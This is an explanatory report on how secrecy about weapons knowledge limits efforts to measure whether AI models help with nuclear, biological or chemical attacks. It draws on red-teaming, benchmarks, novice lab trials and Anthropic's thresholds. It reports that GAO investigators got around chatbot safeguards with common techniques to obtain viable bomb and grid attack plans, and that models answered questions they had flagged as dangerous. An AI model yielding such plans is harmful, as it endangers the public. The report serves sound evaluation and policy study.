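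There is a good argument for this choice, because the forum regards access to high-quality nuclear material, more than knowledge, as an attacker's main obstacle. The group in the earlier example had a 0.9 chance at each of four knowledge steps and a 0.02 chance of getting the material, so its overall chance of success was at most 1.3%. If a model made the group perfect at all four knowledge steps, that ceiling would rise to 2%. If the model's help with planning a theft instead tripled the chance of getting the material to 0.06, the ceiling would rise to 3.9%. For this group, a test of help with theft would be more informative than a test of help with weapon design.

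The experts suggested that AI might help with theft or sabotage by combining scattered public information about a facility, planning and simulating an attack, or deceiving the staff. An assessor can test general versions of these abilities without nuclear secrets, and the forum wants to develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information.

But studying theft still runs into secrecy. The forum acknowledges that much of the critical information about facilities' weaknesses and security procedures is sensitive or classified, which makes it harder to design tests and set thresholds. An assessor might see that a model can write a convincing attack plan and still not know whether the plan would defeat the guards and barriers at a real site. Assessors also learn little from studying theft about states that make their own material, for which help with design and engineering could matter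 most.

Other developers have agreed to government tests in secure settings. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (May 2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing center would examine those companies' models in classified environments before release. The NNSA could also test the models this way if it took part. But the center's charter does not list nuclear weapons among its priorities, so the agreements alone are not evidence of testing for nuclear weapons help.

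### The NNSA partnership in 2026

In early 2026, a dispute that had little to do with testing threatened the partnership between Anthropic and the NNSA. The Defense Department wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

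The phase-out period would have ended around the beginning of September. If the order covered red teaming as well as ordinary use, the NNSA would have had to stop testing Claude by then. The review might have exempted safety work, but public statements leave the outcome unclear. The administration had also rescinded the 2024 instruction to test models for nuclear risk, so the NNSA no longer had an open presidential order on which to base an exemption.

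Anthropic's own documents had meanwhile moved away from nuclear weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four categories of catastrophic risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern sabotage by AI models and automated research. The company explained that it prefers to concentrate on a few threats, chosen partly for the damage they would likely do and for AI's clear role in creating the risk. It also gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Nuclear terrorism might rank low on these criteria, because it has no precedent and an AI model can't supply the nuclear material.

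Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, takes the same approach. Its weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and its table of contents has no section on nuclear risk. The card for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, at least described the NNSA partnership.

Anthropic can probably keep using the classifier without the agency's help, because the indicators describe what users of concern ask about, which should change more slowly than what models can do. The red-team results will go out of date sooner. The models in the 2024 pilot were far weaker than those now on sale, so even a completely reassuring finding about Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be little evidence of whether a current model could supply a step missing from the open literature.

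## How much knowledge about biological weapons is classified

Biology has no born-secret rule, so a biologist who gets a correct and alarming answer about a pathogen from an AI model can look it up or show it to a colleague. Governments do keep some knowledge of biological weapons secret, mostly about the later stages of an attack and about weaknesses in their own defenses. Much of the rest has been published in scientific journals or is practical skill that nobody has written down.

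### Open unless classified

President Reagan set the American policy on university science in National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). His officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting technology from American campuses. A National Academy of Sciences study, sponsored in part by the Defense Department, found that a significant amount of technology was reaching the Soviet Union but that universities and open publication contributed little. Reagan decided that the results of fundamental research should "remain unrestricted" as far as possible. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

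If an agency thinks that university research it funds needs secrecy, it must classify the work, and it should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. It can't restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified research unless a statute allows it. Ashton Carter, a senior Defense Department official, reaffirmed this policy in 2010, according to the National Academies. In a passage that FAS quotes, he called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when national security requires control.

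The exception for statutes leaves the Atomic Energy Act in force. For biology, American law controls who may possess certain dangerous pathogens but has no comparable rule for information about them.

Some information about biological weapons is neither public nor classified, because scientists sometimes keep results to themselves. In 2013, researchers in California discovered a new type of botulinum toxin that had no antidote, and published their work without the genetic sequence. An assessor who wanted the sequence would have had to persuade the researchers to share it, and a security clearance would not have helped.

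Much of the evidence that assessors want is confidential but not necessarily classified. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors, their technical bottlenecks and AI safety assessments in biology is kept confidential to prevent misuse. Some of it belongs to governments, but companies and researchers can also withhold their findings without classifying them.

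### The stages of a biological attack

An attacker has to obtain a biological agent, grow it, process it into a usable form, deliver it and get past the target's defenses. Governments have not published a list of what they keep secret at each stage, but official disclosures and histories of past programs give a rough idea of what is secret.

| Stage | Main kind of knowledge | What governments may hold in secret |
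|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | Mostly published | Reports of who is seeking or selling dangerous strains |
| Growing | Published methods, but reliable results depend on tacit skill | Records of problems in past programs |
| Processing | Mostly tacit, partly secret | Methods that weapons programs developed |
| Delivering | General science published, weapons data partly secret | Results of weapons tests |
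| Evading defenses | Partly published, partly secret | Which vaccines, detectors or plans would fail |

An assessor can find people without clearances who understand the first two stages. Contamination delayed both the American and Soviet weapons programs when they tried to grow organisms in larger quantities, and drug companies regularly have the same problem. An experienced industrial biologist may therefore spot a mistake in a model's advice without knowing anything about weapons.

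Fewer civilians have experience relevant to processing and delivery. Laboratory success is also poor evidence of success at these stages. According to extracts in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, Iraq worked on biological weapons for twenty years and ended up with bombs that would have destroyed most of the liquid agents inside them.

Because secrecy varies by stage, an assessor without a security clearance can reach firmer verdicts about some attackers than others. If novices nearly always fail to obtain or grow an agent, even with the model's help, she can put a low ceiling on their chance of success without any secret data. For a trained team that can already do both, the remaining uncertainty is in the stages governments know most about.

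### What the old weapons programs left behind

The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, and the Soviet program ended in the early 1990s. Nuclear weapons laboratories still employ people who can judge whether a proposed design is feasible. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biology has no such authority, which makes disputes about what is possible hard to settle.

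Written records of the American and Soviet weapons programs survive, and agencies can keep the American ones secret, but the records can't contain everything that made the programs work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from both programs. She found that expertise in civilian biology did not transfer easily to weapons. Leading virologists at Vector, a Soviet center founded in the 1970s, needed about five years to acquire the necessary skills, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. Veterans of the American program, which started without such teachers, told her it needed about two decades.

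Tacit knowledge also fades when people stop using it. So an official cleared to read the old files may know what a program achieved but be unable to repeat it, or to say how much a model's advice would have helped.

Even veterans of bioweapons programs could misjudge how hard it is to make a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe how they would do it, from obtaining the bacteria to releasing them. At each stage he thought of other skills or people they would need, and he concluded that it wasn't so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. An assessor who consults a cleared expert should probably ask about each stage separately before accepting an overall judgment.

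### Secret projects to test what others could do

In the late 1990s, the American government began producing new secret knowledge about biological weapons by imitating parts of what an enemy might do. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on September 4, revealed three of these efforts, which concerned production, delivery and defenses.

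In the production project, Bacchus, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available materials and used it to produce a harmless substitute for a biological agent. *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the GlobalSecurity website, dates the project's start to 1997 and spells its name BACHUS, for "Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures". Officials told the Times that the project showed how easily a terrorist or hostile state could build such a plant. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* describes a second apparent purpose, to find out whether small plants give off signs that could reveal them.

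Bacchus resembles a baseline test for an AI assessment, since it explored what people could do with ordinary commercial equipment. But the builders were Pentagon experts, so their success is weak evidence of what novices could do. They also worked with a harmless organism in a protected location, and did not have to obtain a pathogen or hide from the police. The Nth Country Experiment in nuclear physics was better designed in one respect, because the laboratory chose people who had never worked on weapons.

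In Clear Vision, which also began in 1997, the CIA studied delivery. It had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed germ bombs. After failing to obtain one, the agency built a replica without a fuse or other parts needed for a working weapon. A contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, ran two sets of tests with harmless substances to see how the device dispersed its contents under different atmospheric conditions.

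Project Jefferson, under the Defense Intelligence Agency, included a plan to recreate a modified anthrax strain and test whether it could defeat the vaccine given to American soldiers. Russian scientists had published a 1997 account of the strain, which resisted Russia's own, different vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon planned to recreate the strain because American officials had asked for a sample and never received it. When the press reported the plan, the Defense Department said it had not yet made the strain and would first complete legal reviews and briefings to Congress.

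The disclosures covered the purpose and outline of each project. Neither Miller and colleagues nor Brugger reported how well the replica bomb worked or which signs the Nevada plant gave off. An assessor judging a model's advice on delivery might want the bomb results, because they could show whether a plausible suggestion would fail in the open air. The test of the anthrax vaccine could have produced a more sensitive secret, since an enemy would learn from a bad result how to get past a defense that soldiers relied on.

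Officials gave a similar reason for opposing a draft agreement to strengthen the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The draft would have required countries to disclose some of their defensive research sites and open them to inspection. Miller and colleagues reported that many American officials thought this would show enemies where the country was most vulnerable. The Pentagon's spokeswoman denied that protecting the secret projects had anything to do with why the United States rejected the draft.

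Secrecy also hid the projects from people who might have corrected them. The Pentagon did not report the Nevada plant to the White House, and officials said nobody had briefed President Clinton on the programs. Government lawyers concluded that Clear Vision was defensive and therefore legal, but a State Department official argued that the treaty forbade building even part of a germ bomb. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal" and wanted such work done openly.

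After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the government spent far more on defensive biology. Annual civilian spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005, according to Tucker in *Biological Threat Assessment*. The new research attracted thousands of academic scientists. As a result, many more people understood dangerous pathogens, though few had experience with weapons. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* argues that threat-assessment projects could make attacks more likely by weakening the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

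Government studies of the threat also left some questions unanswered. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote in 2008 that Homeland Security's assessment of bioterrorism did not show how serious the danger was compared with other threats, including natural disease. Someone assessing AI misuse would need a comparison of this kind to set a threshold.

### Who judged the bird flu papers

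In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers about changes that allowed H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a substitute for people in flu experiments. The papers were useful evidence that the virus might become able to cause a pandemic, but they might also help someone produce a dangerous strain.

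The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that could only give advice, to judge the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings and leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains that selected scientists would have received the full versions.

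The board had the scientific papers but little help from the intelligence agencies. Kathleen Vogel wrote in International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* that the main intelligence units for such threats had no access to the manuscripts or the board's discussions until after this first recommendation. The board also relied mostly on written material. Its members spoke to Fouchier and Kawaoka but did not visit the laboratories or interview in depth the teams that did the experiments, so they could not tell how much unwritten skill another group would need.

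The second review used more information. At a World Health Organization meeting of flu experts in February 2012, the two scientists presented unpublished data and clarified their results. Kawaoka told Scientific American (*Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*) that data on how the virus was evolving in the wild had clarified the threat, but that confidentiality prevented him from giving details. The NSABB then met on March 29 and 30 to consider revised papers, more unpublished data and a classified security briefing.

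According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after scientific clarifications. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the mutations did, and called the data "immediately and directly enabling".

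These 18 people had read the same papers, and the government had arranged a classified briefing for the meeting. They still disagreed about what the ferret experiments showed, which was a question for virologists, and about whether the findings would soon help people who track flu outbreaks. In its published reasons, the majority did not discuss which terrorists or states might use the work, but the members could not have published classified evidence even if it had influenced them. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) quotes the board as saying that additional information had "changed the board's risk-benefit calculation", but does not say how much of that information was classified.

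The board found no workable way to share sensitive but unclassified findings with people who legitimately needed them, though members on both sides called for one. Vogel (2013) concluded in *Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments* that American intelligence analysts also lacked adequate resources to evaluate experiments of this kind. The virologists and analysts needed each other's help in this case, because evaluating the experiments required knowledge of both virology and possible attackers.

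### Are written instructions enough?

Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argue that publication is less dangerous than many officials think, because written instructions contain only a small part of the knowledge an experiment requires. Scientists learn the rest by working beside someone who can already do the experiment. Some of this knowledge is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it. It may also be specific to one organism, so a group that fails with one and switches to another has to relearn many things.

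Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from Vogel's research on the laboratory in New York that made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a result published in 2002. A Belgian scientist spent about a year there learning one technique and eventually succeeded. Although the technique was taught in schools, he could not repeat it when he returned home. The scientists suspected that a difference in local conditions, perhaps the water, had caused the failure.

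Secrecy makes this kind of learning harder for attackers. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that covert programs restrict the spread of knowledge among their own staff. A group that separates its scientists to avoid discovery also prevents them from learning from one another.

Past programs support her view that biological weapons are difficult to develop, but they are weaker evidence of how difficult the smallest attack that could cause mass harm would be. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over about sixty years and, she says, did not get beyond exploratory work on engineered pathogens. The United States spent $700 million over 27 years on a small arsenal. Both governments wanted reliable military weapons, and an attacker who would accept a less reliable one might need much less development. But Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program also failed,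 after the group spent about $10 million on it over six years.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI assessors have relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist without formal expertise who carried out complex chemical syntheses in 2011 to make explosives. They also reviewed efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, and concluded that written text can convey these tasks. From such cases they listed "elements of success", including acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, that a language model can describe in words.

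They then held conversations with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024. They found that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from commercially obtained synthetic DNA, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. They support better benchmarks, but warned in an earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, that it might already be too late for these to make a difference.

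Both sides of the dispute therefore cite polio, though not necessarily the same laboratory method. Brent and McKelvey judged the accuracy of what the models wrote. The Belgian scientist had a year of personal teaching, which is better than accurate writing, and still failed when he got home. Brent and McKelvey's Norwegian case also concerns chemistry, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks biology is harder mainly because living organisms behave unpredictably. A single success is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried something similar and failed.

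Unlike a journal article, a model can respond when a user describes a failed attempt and asks what went wrong, and it can do so again after the next attempt. Some of the knowledge that researchers call tacit may just be knowledge that nobody wrote down, and a model could supply it. In her interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that scientists persist through repeated failures when they have seen someone else succeed. A model might give a user some of that confidence, although it can't demonstrate the work. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* accepts much of her history but doubts her optimism that progress in biotechnology won't drastically weaken the barriers.

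As an invented example, suppose a novice without a model has a 20% chance of finding a correct method and a 2% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 0.4%. A model raises the first figure to 90%. If it doesn't improve practical skill, the overall chance rises to 1.8%. If its advice also raises the chance of carrying out the method to 20%, the overall chance rises to 18%. A perfect score on a written test is consistent with either outcome.

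An assessor probably could not learn from classified files which outcome is closer to the truth, since the old programs had no language models. Researchers can test the question directly in laboratory trials with novices, using harmless organisms and no secret data. The files might be more useful for assessing a trained group, if they record which practical problems delayed experienced scientists and how those scientists solved them.

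Both sides also give reasons to doubt a common argument from early 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes an American commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that because language models provided no information beyond what was on the internet, they did not significantly increase the risk. If practical skill is the main obstacle, new information was the wrong thing to look for. If a model can teach some of that skill, it can add to the danger by explaining information that is already public.

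### What AI developers lacked in 2024

The Department of Homeland Security studied these risks for President Biden and finished its report in April 2024. According to Axios' *DHS*, officials wrote that "inconsistent access to relevant CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] expertise" was one reason for industry, government and universities to keep working together. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office responsible, told FedScoop that the companies behind the leading models all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job" (*DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*).

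A developer could have obtained much of this expertise by hiring biologists, but some of the department's recommendations suggest that secrecy was part of the problem. It recommended that federal agencies agree on common guidance about what to classify where AI overlaps with these weapons. Without that guidance, a cautious official might refuse to discuss something that another agency considered harmless.

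The department also proposed government training for people who test models, including instruction on particular high-risk materials and methods of dissemination. Trainees would need a background check or a security clearance. A background check is much easier to get than a clearance, so this would have let the government share some sensitive but unclassified knowledge with testers in private companies.

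Another proposal was to keep some sensitive biological and chemical data out of public databases that developers use to train models. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* reported that none of the findings was an enforceable mandate. DHS planned to pursue them through existing coordination groups.

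## Testing a model for biological and chemical weapons help from open evidence

Testers without access to classified data can question a model, ask scientists to try to misuse it, and watch volunteers attempt laboratory work with its help. They need people who know the right answers or can recognize a workable plan. Many people outside government have this expertise in biology and chemistry, at least for the early stages of an attack.

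### Question sets with expert answers

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, has 322 illustrated questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The later Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of the model.

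The question writers needed no classified information, and any virologist can dispute their answers. But specialists got almost four in five questions wrong, which makes the answer key harder to trust. The writers may know more about each problem than their colleagues do, or they may have marked some good answers as wrong.

High scores are also weak evidence that a model would help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write these questions in technical language, yet people often read the scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

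In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the Commerce Department's testing center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%.

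DualChem's questions are deliberately ambiguous, so a user could ask them for a good or a bad purpose. Scale found that models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and that their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. These findings are better evidence about the models' safeguards than about uplift.

Scale's research lead said the company also wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. To work that out from DualChem scores, an assessor would need to know how well novices do on the same questions with a search engine.

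A score on single questions also doesn't translate directly into success at a project. If a project required correct answers to five questions as hard as DualChem's, and the user could not spot mistakes, the best model would get all five right about 14% of the time (0.67⁵) and a typical model about 3%. A trained chemist who could catch the errors would do much better with the same model.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its expertise on risks, while Scale contributed its skill at building tests. In this way, an agency can steer a test toward what worries it without explaining why. Scale withholds the test data so that models can't learn the answers. The data aren't classified, but withholding them has one of the same drawbacks as classification, because outside chemists can't correct the answer key.

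### Expert red teaming

In red teaming, experts judge a model's answers themselves instead of checking them against a fixed answer key. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on biology with red teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests. For chemistry, *Section 2* reports red teaming by two experts with experience in defense against chemical weapons. They may have gained this experience in government, so even an unclassified test can benefit from experience with secret work.

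Such exercises are usually small. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of a later Anthropic verdict, found that the human tests supporting that verdict may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. If one expert in five would find a serious way to misuse a model, three experts chosen at random would all miss it about 51% of the time, and ten would about 11% of the time.

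The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tried a different kind of red teaming in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, investigators got feasible attack plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each. Two plans were for homemade bombs and two were for attacks on the electrical grid; none involved biological or chemical weapons. The investigators triggered each platform's safeguards but got around them with common techniques.

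GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department. These methods don't require classified weapons data.

The commander was a good choice of judge because bomb squads deal with homemade devices as part of their job. Few virologists have comparable experience with biological weapons.

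GAO's result is also limited as a measure of uplift. The investigators said the platforms combined existing information into viable plans in hours, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. That estimates the time saved, but an expert's judgment that a plan is viable doesn't show how often someone following it would succeed. ABC News also reported that GAO ran the experiment only once on each platform.

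### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In 2024, Righetti proposed giving beginners a laboratory to see what they could do. A modified version of that experiment ran in the summer of 2025, in a study by Hong and colleagues on which Righetti was a senior author. They describe it as the largest and longest study of its kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

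The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

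The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate that specialists and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success on all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
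| Success at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Success at growing cells, people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, but this is only limited evidence of safety. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced novices' chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues estimated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, an 80% chance would require more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

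More participants with AI models than without them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Those with AI models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

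In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

The trial also complicates the argument that people need a teacher to acquire tacit knowledge. More than half the participants who had only the internet managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. An assessor who assumed nearly all these participants would fail would have set the baseline much too low.

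These results are for models from mid-2025, and current models are much stronger. Better models could remove errors in DNA sequences, even if people still need practice in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Trials on paper have found larger effects. In Anthropic's virology trial for Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for those using Mythos Preview as an agent. Participants wrote laboratory protocols but did not have to carry them out. The models were also newer than those in the Boston trial, so comparing the two results can't show how much of a gain on paper would carry over to a laboratory.

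### Known flaws in uplift trials

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 uplift studies that its interviewees, all practitioners, had run or were running. Six were about biology, and seven of the 16 tested for worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants, so the Boston trial was larger than most.

Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems and considered only one specific to language models, which is that the treatment can change during the study. A drug company can give every patient the same pill, but AI companies often update their products. Participants in the Boston trial got access to GPT-5 after about six weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Paskov and colleagues suggest using fixed versions of models. This makes a trial easier to interpret, but its results may describe a model that people no longer use.

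Keeping AI away from the comparison group is difficult too. Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI. The internet alone may also be the wrong baseline. If attackers can already download a capable model, comparing a new model with the internet alone measures the effect of AI in general. To decide whether to release the new model, an assessor needs to know how much it adds to the models attackers already have.

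Participants may also differ from attackers. Most researchers recruited whoever they could easily reach through partner organizations, social media or direct contact. Paid students have less reason to persist than someone who wants to cause harm, and they may be worse at using AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training, but 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis.

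Secrecy affects this evidence even when none of it is classified. Three of the 16 studies were not expected to be published for proprietary or security reasons, and published studies often omit details of their methods for safety reasons. Only one of the people interviewed worked for an AI company. Paskov and colleagues propose shared collections of test tasks and common rules for protecting sensitive information to let researchers compare more of their work.

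The US government has only begun to set standards for these studies. NIST announced the first public draft of a guide, SP 2400-801, on November 24 in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so developers making decisions in late 2026 had no final version to follow.

### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Hong and colleagues used adeno-associated virus, a gene therapy virus that isn't known to cause disease. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on designing RNA sequences and making predictions about the same virus's protein shell. For Mythos 5.2, the company ran one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths.

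An assessor can learn about a weapon from a stand-in only if it resembles the real task in the ways that matter. It isn't enough for both to be equally difficult. In this invented example, 10% of people succeed at each task without a model:

| Task | Main reason people fail | Success without the model | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | They choose the wrong published method | 10% | 60% |
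| Real task | They make mistakes in the physical work | 10% | 12% |

A trial with the stand-in would find an uplift of 50 percentage points, but the true uplift is two. If the reasons for failure were swapped between the stand-in and the real task, the trial would miss nearly all of the danger. The assessor therefore has to know both how often people fail at the real task and why.

Civilians have little experience with processing and delivery, so a cleared specialist could help by judging whether a proposed stand-in is close enough. But officials might hesitate to give even that answer, because approving one stand-in and rejecting another would suggest where the real obstacle is.

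Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts on the study's design, and the board authorized publication. This is one way to get advice from people who may know sensitive information without including that information in the study.

Their trial still left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers made the DNA task easier than it would be in practice. Participants also practiced the steps separately instead of combining them into one project. The trial did not cover processing or delivery.

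These omissions mostly made success easier, so an assessor can use the result to estimate an upper limit on a novice's chance of success. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 13%. If the real task were at least as hard as the stand-in, a similar novice with the same models and eight weeks would have at most about a 13% chance of completing these steps, and a lower chance of carrying out a whole attack. This limit would not apply to someone who worked for two years or found an easier route.

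### Anthropic's decisions in late 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it described a model with CB-1 capabilities as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which the company considers the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

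Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for approved organizations. Claude Opus is a separate model for more routine work. Anthropic judged, with varying confidence, that all the models below fell short of CB-2.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's published reasoning on CB-2 |
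|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | By August 2026 | A "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Only modestly different from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Strong at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but poor at judging what is new or important |

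The verdict on Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on the wording of a threshold. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below CB-2. Anthropic then updated the threshold for novel weapons in its August risk report, so the September verdicts may be based on a slightly different standard.

Anthropic relied heavily on comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic concluded that these limited its ability to replace scarce experts. This shortcut is reasonable if the earlier verdict was right, but an error in that verdict would carry over to Opus 5.5.

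The evidence for Mythos 5.2 included trials with 16 participants in each scenario. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results. Graders scored the teams' reports partly on feasibility, and no report got more than 3 out of 10. But the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

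The model seems to have saved a lot of time, since 16 hours is about two working days, but it did not lead anyone to a plan that the graders considered very feasible. Anthropic's verdict makes sense if judgment is what developers of novel weapons lack, but a team that already had good judgment might benefit a lot from the speed. The estimates of time saved are also opinions, and a comparison group working without the model could have tested them.

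Classified knowledge might matter less for CB-2 than for some known weapons, because graders have no established answers to check against when a weapon has never been made. They have to judge novelty and feasibility from general expertise. The exception would be an idea that looks new in the open literature but that a past weapons program tried. A specialist with access to the program's files could say whether the idea had failed or whether the graders had underrated it.

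Anthropic restricted the models even though they did not reach the CB-2 threshold. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the company again put strong safeguards on Fable and required organizations to apply for Mythos. Safeguards can also change after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

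*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that many real decisions fall between the two thresholds. It proposes adding warning levels based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. These levels would give developers more notice, but someone would still have to identify the bottlenecks correctly.

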